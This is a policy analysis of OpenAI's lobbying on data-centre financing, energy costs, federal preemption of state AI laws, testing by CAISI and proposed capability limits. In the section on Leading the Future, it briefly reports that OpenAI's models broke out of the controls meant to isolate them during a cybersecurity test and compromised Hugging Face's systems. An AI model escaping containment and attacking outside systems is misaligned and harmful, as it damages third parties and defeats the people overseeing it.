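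Altman then wrote, in a post quoted by SpaceDaily, "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters." He suggested that governments might instead build and own AI infrastructure and keep the gains. According to Reuters' *OpenAI discussed government loan guarantees for chip plants, not data centers* (2025), he said OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees for chip factories but had not formally applied for any. The company had by then committed to spend $1.4 trillion on compute over eight years, or about $175 billion a year, almost nine times its annualised revenue.

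OpenAI's published requests fit the denial unevenly:

| Date | Request | Who would benefit directly |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Purchase commitments and credit enhancements for AI infrastructure, "such as" new energy sources | Power developers, though the wording could cover data centres |
| March 2025 | Government purchases of compute, guarantees, loans and tax credits | Companies building data centres |
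| September 2025 | Loan guarantees for buying American-made chips | AI companies as borrowers, chip factories as sellers |
| October 2025 | Loans and guarantees for manufacturers | Makers of grid parts and materials |
| October 2025 | Manufacturing tax credit for data centres | Owners of data centres |

Altman was right that none of these papers requests a guarantee for OpenAI by name, and the guarantees in the October submission are for manufacturers. But in March Lehane listed guarantees among the ways to finance data centres, and in September OpenAI wanted them to reduce "financing costs for AI companies procuring high-cost chips". Chips are the most expensive part of an AI data centre, so guaranteeing the loans that pay for them comes very close to guaranteeing the data centre. Friar had more or less described OpenAI's published policy. Altman's denial may well be true if he meant that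 OpenAI no longer wanted this kind of help, but it does not accurately describe what the company had asked for.

He also had to explain the tax credit, which he called "super different than loan guarantees to OpenAI" in a post quoted by LexisNexis. The difference can be worse for taxpayers, because a guarantee costs money only if the borrower fails, while a credit costs money every time a company builds, even if it would have built anyway. The credit's advantage is that it gives the government no reason to rescue anyone later.

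In a letter to Sacks and the OSTP on 18 November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, contrasted the denial with OpenAI's March and October submissions. She suspected OpenAI of tying itself so closely to the government and the economy that Washington would have to step in. She was right about the tax credit, but her claim that OpenAI wanted Defense Production Act loans to prop up its data centres overstates the October request. Lehane asked for that money for manufacturers, although they would be selling to data centres.

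Sacks's reply weakens OpenAI's argument more than Warren's letter does. If other American companies can replace a failed one, competition with China is no reason to protect any one AI company's lenders. That competition could still justify public money for transmission lines and power plants, which would be useful to whichever companies survived.

### Paying its own way

By early 2026 the more pressing question was whether data centres were raising other people's electricity bills. On 20 January, OpenAI promised in *Stargate Community* (2026) to pay its own way on energy so that its sites would not increase local prices. In Wisconsin its partners agreed to cover all the investment in power infrastructure through a special electricity rate. In Michigan they would pay for new battery storage, and in Texas SB Energy planned to build most of the supply for a campus in Milam County. Bloomberg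 Government's *OpenAI Says It Will Pay for Energy Upgrades at Stargate Sites* (2026) noted that many details were still missing. Semafor's *OpenAI vows not to increase consumers’ energy prices* (2026) pointed out that the effect of data centres on household budgets is disputed, since lower property taxes can offset higher bills.

In March the White House obtained a similar pledge from the technology companies. Fortune (2026) reported that the power industry's lobby welcomed the pledge, while the environmental group Evergreen Action objected that customers could not check whether companies kept their word.

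In April, OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) made the promise that data centres would pay for themselves part of a wider programme. It proposes faster grid expansion, financed by public-private partnerships, and a Public Wealth Fund that would pay citizens a share of the growth from AI. The sovereign wealth fund of March 2025 was meant to bring capital to AI infrastructure, so the emphasis had moved from the industry's needs to the public's, though only partly. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, points out that the new fund would invest in AI companies and in firms that adopt AI, which would tie citizens' payments to the industry's success. He also notes that the grid section includes subsidies and investment credits for energy alongside the promise about data centres.

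Several policy specialists credited the paper with raising the subject. In *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026), Lucia Velasco of the Inter-American Development Bank said OpenAI was right that governments were behind, but was also "the most interested party" in the outcome. Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser, had heard most of the ideas in Senate forums in 2023 and found no mechanism for carrying them out. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment called the paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* was much more favourable, describing the paper as more visionary than anything public institutions had produced.

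In *The Doublespeak in OpenAI's 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age'*, Nemitz (2026), a former European Commission official, likes the idea that data centres should pay their own way, but asks how anyone could know whether they do if their energy use stays secret. He writes that in the Netherlands, Microsoft and Google returned blank forms or no data about their data centres, citing business confidentiality.

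OpenAI addressed part of this in its June policy agenda. It supports laws requiring transparency about data centres' water and electricity use, with exceptions for trade secrets and commercial sensitivities, roughly the grounds on which the Dutch forms were left blank. It also wants state regulators to create "large load tariffs", special rates that make data centres pay the extra costs they cause. A tariff is better than a pledge because a regulator can enforce it. But a tariff that covers new lines and plants may not protect households if data centres push up the market price of power or gas.

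### What Washington adopted, and what is going up

By October 2025 the federal government had taken steps resembling several of OpenAI's requests. In a July executive order, Trump told agencies to identify exclusions from environmental review for large data centres and their power supply. He also told the Commerce Department to set up financial support, which could include loans, guarantees, tax incentives and purchase agreements. In October the Energy Department asked the federal electricity regulator to write standard rules for connecting large customers to the grid. The government had also invested in a rare earths producer and was working on a reserve of critical minerals.

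OpenAI may have had some influence on this, but the timing does not prove it. Trump had pushed for two-year environmental reviews in his first term, and Lehane himself described the financing tools in his March submission as solutions the administration had already proposed. The tax credit for data centres and the 100-gigawatt target were still requests in October. By June 2026 OpenAI was asking for "industry-neutral" tax incentives, a term that would not normally describe a credit aimed at AI data centres.

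Stargate went ahead in the meantime. In October 2025 OpenAI counted nearly 7 gigawatts of planned capacity, towards a goal of 10. In August 2026 it leased a single 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy, according to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026). Not all of the planned capacity is operating yet. The New Mexico site, for instance, is still under construction, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects its computing power for late 2028.

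Public opinion has turned against such projects. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* cites a March 2026 Gallup poll in which 71 per cent of American adults opposed AI data centres in their area, and a Pew survey from that summer in which 54 per cent called data centres mostly bad for the environment, up from 39 per cent in January. Combs's *OpenAI promises to listen to communities on data centres after election result* (2026) reported that, two days after the November midterms, OpenAI promised to listen to communities about what it now calls "compute campuses". Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026) reported that the company was discussing whether to revise its capacity expectations for 2027 after wins by candidates who favour restrictions.

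On 19 November, Texas approved a 2,582-megawatt plant of 620 gas engines for OpenAI's Frontier campus in Shackelford County (Thomas, 2026, *Texas Clears the Way*). The state had only just resumed issuing such permits after a two-month pause. OpenAI's examples for its economic zones, however, had been solar farms, wind farms and reactors. A private gas plant keeps most of the cost off other customers' bills, but it exposes its neighbours to the exhaust. The governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, promised during her campaign to halt all data centre permits until the state has new safeguards.

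## Voluntary testing in exchange for relief from state law

States can delay an AI company by refusing permits for its power plants, and they can also pass laws about its models. In the Blueprint, OpenAI offers the federal government voluntary testing in exchange for relief from some of those laws. The offer takes up a single paragraph, but OpenAI has since revised the terms several times, making them much more demanding for companies.

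### The original offer

The exchange would work like this:

1. A company that develops large language models volunteers to work with the federal government.
2. The company and the government agree on what to test the models for, run the tests and exchange information. The government brings in experts with access to classified intelligence on threats, and the company uses what it learns to improve its safeguards.
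3. In return, the company gets federal preemption of state rules "on the types of risks that the same national security agencies would handle".

That promise is worded narrowly. If federal agencies test whether a model helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons, a state could not impose its own rules about those dangers on a participating company, but it could still regulate hiring software or chatbots for children. Elsewhere, though, the Blueprint calls for AI rules that "apply nationwide" and criticizes state regulation in general. The role it describes for states is mostly trying out AI in schools and hospitals.

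It is also unusual for preemption to depend on which companies sign up, since federal law normally displaces state law for everyone. The nearest comparison is probably banking, where a bank with a national charter is exempt from some state laws. But a national bank also has a federal supervisor that can fine it, and OpenAI proposes nothing similar. Participation would be voluntary, and the Blueprint includes no penalties and no consequence for failing a test. As written, the proposal would let a company learn that its model gives real help to someone making a biological weapon, release the model anyway and keep its exemption. OpenAI presumably did not intend that, and Congress could rule it out, but the omission is serious because the public would be giving up legal protection in exchange for the testing.

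### Rules of the road

The Blueprint's proposals for everyday uses of AI are mostly advice to companies. On child safety, they cover only sexual abuse material, not what a chatbot might say to a lonely teenager. The Blueprint recommends that companies guard against such material throughout development, prevent other developers from using their models to generate it, and work with the police.

OpenAI wants anyone building with AI to attach data showing the origin of all AI-generated images, sound and video, using a common standard such as the one from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. It also wants large companies to report publicly on their progress towards better provenance methods.

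OpenAI also writes that users should be responsible for the effects of what they do with AI, "in exchange for having so much freedom". This is fair when a fraudster clones someone's voice, but much less fair when the harm comes from how the product behaves, since drivers are not usually held responsible for faulty brakes.

OpenAI's June 2026 policy agenda puts far more of the burden on companies. It supports legal requirements for provenance signals, age checks, regular risk assessments, parental controls, independent audits and limits on advertising to minors. OpenAI still leaves youth protection to the states. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued the company in October 2026 over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. The January 2025 offer would not have blocked such a suit, because harm to children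 from a chatbot is not a national security risk.

### How the terms changed

| Date | What companies would do | What would happen to state law |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Volunteer for tests they help to define | Preemption, for participants, of rules on the same national security risks |
| March 2025 | Volunteer through a single federal "front door" | Liability protections for participants, including preemption of rules on frontier model security |
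| October 2025 | Volunteer to partner with CAISI | The same, extended to frontier model "security and safety" |
| June 2026 | Submit the most capable models to mandatory CAISI evaluation, with yearly audits | Preemption of laws on the same frontier risks once a comprehensive federal framework is in place |
| September 2026 | Obey mandatory national rules based on capability | States keep legislating until Congress acts |

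In March 2025 Lehane made preemption the first proposal in his submission to OSTP, citing the 781 AI-related bills that state legislators had already introduced that year. That number supports his case less than it seems to, because most bills never pass. The bills also covered every subject connected with AI, while the preemption he wanted applied only to rules on frontier model security. His one example of such a rule was California's SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models guard against catastrophic harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed it six months earlier.

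Lehane also proposed a larger reward for participants, adding "liability protections", which might have covered lawsuits as well as regulations, and an easier route to government contracts. He conceded in a footnote that preemption "will require an act of Congress", so the White House could not grant the main benefit by itself.

Lehane's October submission proposed the same relief from state law for companies that partnered with CAISI. Four weeks earlier, Newsom had signed SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. OpenAI was seeking relief from such laws before California's had taken effect. It would have given up little in exchange, since it had already agreed in 2024 to let CAISI's predecessor test its models.

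The terms changed most in June 2026, when OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The paper proposes what the company calls reverse federalism, in which states develop matching laws first and Congress then adopts them nationally, using SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as templates. A federal law would require companies to assess severe risks, publish their safety frameworks, hire an outside auditor every year, report serious incidents, secure their model weights and protect whistleblowers. OpenAI also wants enforceable consequences and opposes "blanket safe harbors from responsibility", which is hard to reconcile with the liability protections it had wanted eight months before.

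CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before release. It could recommend changes but not block a release, though the developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. Federal agencies would also stop using unevaluated frontier systems, so a company that skipped the test would at least lose government business.

The plan has two weaknesses. If CAISI misses its deadline, even for lack of staff or computers, the company may release the model without penalty, so Congress could disable the system by underfunding it. The order of events is also unclear. Preemption would begin once the federal framework was "in place", but mandatory evaluations would begin only once CAISI had the necessary expertise. If passing a statute is enough to put the framework in place, states could lose their laws years before mandatory testing starts.

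*In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (Farrell, 2026) describes the framework as a break with the administration. Mowshowitz had complained that the Blueprint ignored the worst dangers. He was a little warmer in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, taking a "glass half full view" of OpenAI's warning about AI that speeds up its own development, but he noted that the company was still not describing the full problem.

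On 9 September 2026 Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, went further. He called for mandatory national rules that depend on what a model can do, and wrote that states should "fill the vacuum and raise the bar" until Congress acts. OpenAI endorsed four California bills that were on their way to Newsom:

- SB 813, on approving organisations to assess AI risks
- AB 1405, on standards for AI auditors
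- SB 1119, on companion chatbots used by children and teenagers
- AB 1864, on screening orders for synthetic DNA

### What happened in Washington

Congress considered a much blunter form of preemption in 2025. In May the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a large tax and spending bill, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In November Republican lawmakers were circulating new wording (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but that attempt also failed.

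In December 2025 Trump instead signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband money. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, has opposed every federal move towards preemption since then and argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). But an agency can override state law if Congress has given it the power, though an order alone cannot. Lehane made roughly the same point in his footnote. The order did not stop California's legislature from passing the four bills.

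In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, drafted a bill that would preempt state laws on AI development for three years (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). It would also write existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). The draft is milder than the 2025 ban because it would last for less time and leave states free to regulate many uses of AI. A safety group still objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

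Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Some House Democrats wanted to delay the autumn recess until safeguards passed, but CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* described Congress as stalled. By early December, Congress had not passed a law preempting state rules on frontier AI.

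The Democrats' victory in the November elections makes a federal law more likely. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the election but thinks a federal standard could now follow. Trump will still have to sign any bill unless Congress can override his veto. A deal would therefore probably need real safety duties to win Democratic votes and some preemption of state law to win his signature, and OpenAI's June framework includes both.

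### The dispute over preemption

The best argument for preemption is that state governments lack the specialists and classified information needed to check whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent. But this is a reason for federal testing, not for ending state law. California can require a company to publish its safety plan and report its accidents without access to classified information, and there is no obvious reason why federal testing and state law could not operate together.

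A single standard would also avoid the waste of fifty different audits of the same model, but so far the states have not produced fifty different standards for frontier safety. OpenAI itself writes that the California, New York and Illinois laws "share common requirements", which makes them easier for Congress to copy but also less urgent to remove.

Lehane's 2025 argument that preemption would help AI companies "of all sizes" is weak for frontier safety laws. SB 1047 was aimed mainly at models that cost more than $100 million to train, and most of SB 53's duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Lehane now says that frontier rules should apply only to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories". A start-up may well struggle with differing state rules on hiring software or medical chatbots, but OpenAI's proposals would leave most of those rules in place.

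Opponents fear that Congress will remove working state rules before federal ones exist. The 2025 ban, the broadest attempt at preemption, would have done this. It would also have made reverse federalism, OpenAI's favoured route to a national standard, almost impossible, because Congress would have had no working state laws to copy. The three-year draft raises a smaller version of the same problem, since states could not improve their rules on AI development while it lasted.

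Opponents also worry that the largest laboratories will write the federal rules that replace state laws. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) notes that OpenAI offered a complete framework just when Washington was looking for one, in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders. The worry is reasonable, though reverse federalism limits it somewhat. If Congress starts from laws that states have already passed, a company has less room to write its own, but it has much more room on details that no state has settled, such as whether CAISI can stop a release.

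### Leading the Future

Critics also doubt OpenAI's support for state laws because its president, Greg Brockman, is a major donor to Leading the Future, which wants one federal law to override the states. The group is a super PAC, meaning it can spend unlimited money on campaigns as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) lists $25 million from Brockman and his wife Anna, and the same from each founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026), Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI praised some of OpenAI's ideas on auditing and incident reporting but also pointed to Leading the Future. The article added that people consider Lehane a force behind the super PAC.

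Stan (2026) argues in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* that these positions are consistent once one asks "who holds the pen". In Stan's view, OpenAI will accept state or federal rules, voluntary or mandatory, as long as it helps write them.

OpenAI has a different explanation. Lehane writes that the company had previously declined to endorse some of the California bills and reconsidered "in light of the recent jump in capabilities". This explanation is supported by an accident that could have changed the company's mind about voluntary testing. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the company's models broke through the controls meant to isolate them during a cybersecurity test and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

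But the politics were also changing. Hashim and Irwin found that Leading the Future reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), the AI super PACs were already changing tactics because of a backlash from both parties. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) showed that in competitive races, most of the money from crypto and AI super PACs went to losing candidates. A company in OpenAI's position had good reason to move towards regulation even if its models had not improved.

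Both explanations are probably partly true. Brockman's donations are his own, and OpenAI also eventually wants a national law that overrides the states. But OpenAI now wants states to keep passing laws until Congress adopts strong ones, which conflicts with what Hashim and Irwin describe as the super PAC's purpose of discouraging regulation. If Congress offered preemption with weak federal rules, OpenAI would have to decide whether to oppose it, which would be a useful test of its sincerity.

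### Limits on capability

Shortly before the elections, Lehane told *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) that OpenAI would talk "more and more about the concept of speed limits", meaning mandatory safeguards for the most powerful systems. Brockman and Altman took this idea furthest on 30 November, when they wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future.

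Their proposal has two principles, according to Constantin. The first is that the limit on how far AI may exceed people can loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The second is that a lab should have to show that its safeguards are good enough before it passes each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

To measure capability, OpenAI suggests perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in four, its perplexity is about 4. A perfect predictor would score 1, so lower is better. Labs could compare scores fairly easily if they all used the same text and none had trained on it. But perplexity does not capture everything that matters for safety. Two models could predict text equally well, yet one could be far more dangerous because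 its developer had also trained it to work alone for days with hacking tools.

The proposal adds a consequence for failing, which was missing in January 2025. Under the Blueprint, a company could do badly on a government test and lose nothing. Under the June framework, it would have to publish the result but could still release the model. Now a lab without adequate safeguards would have to stop at the threshold. Someone would need the power to enforce that, and in June OpenAI specifically argued against giving that power to CAISI.
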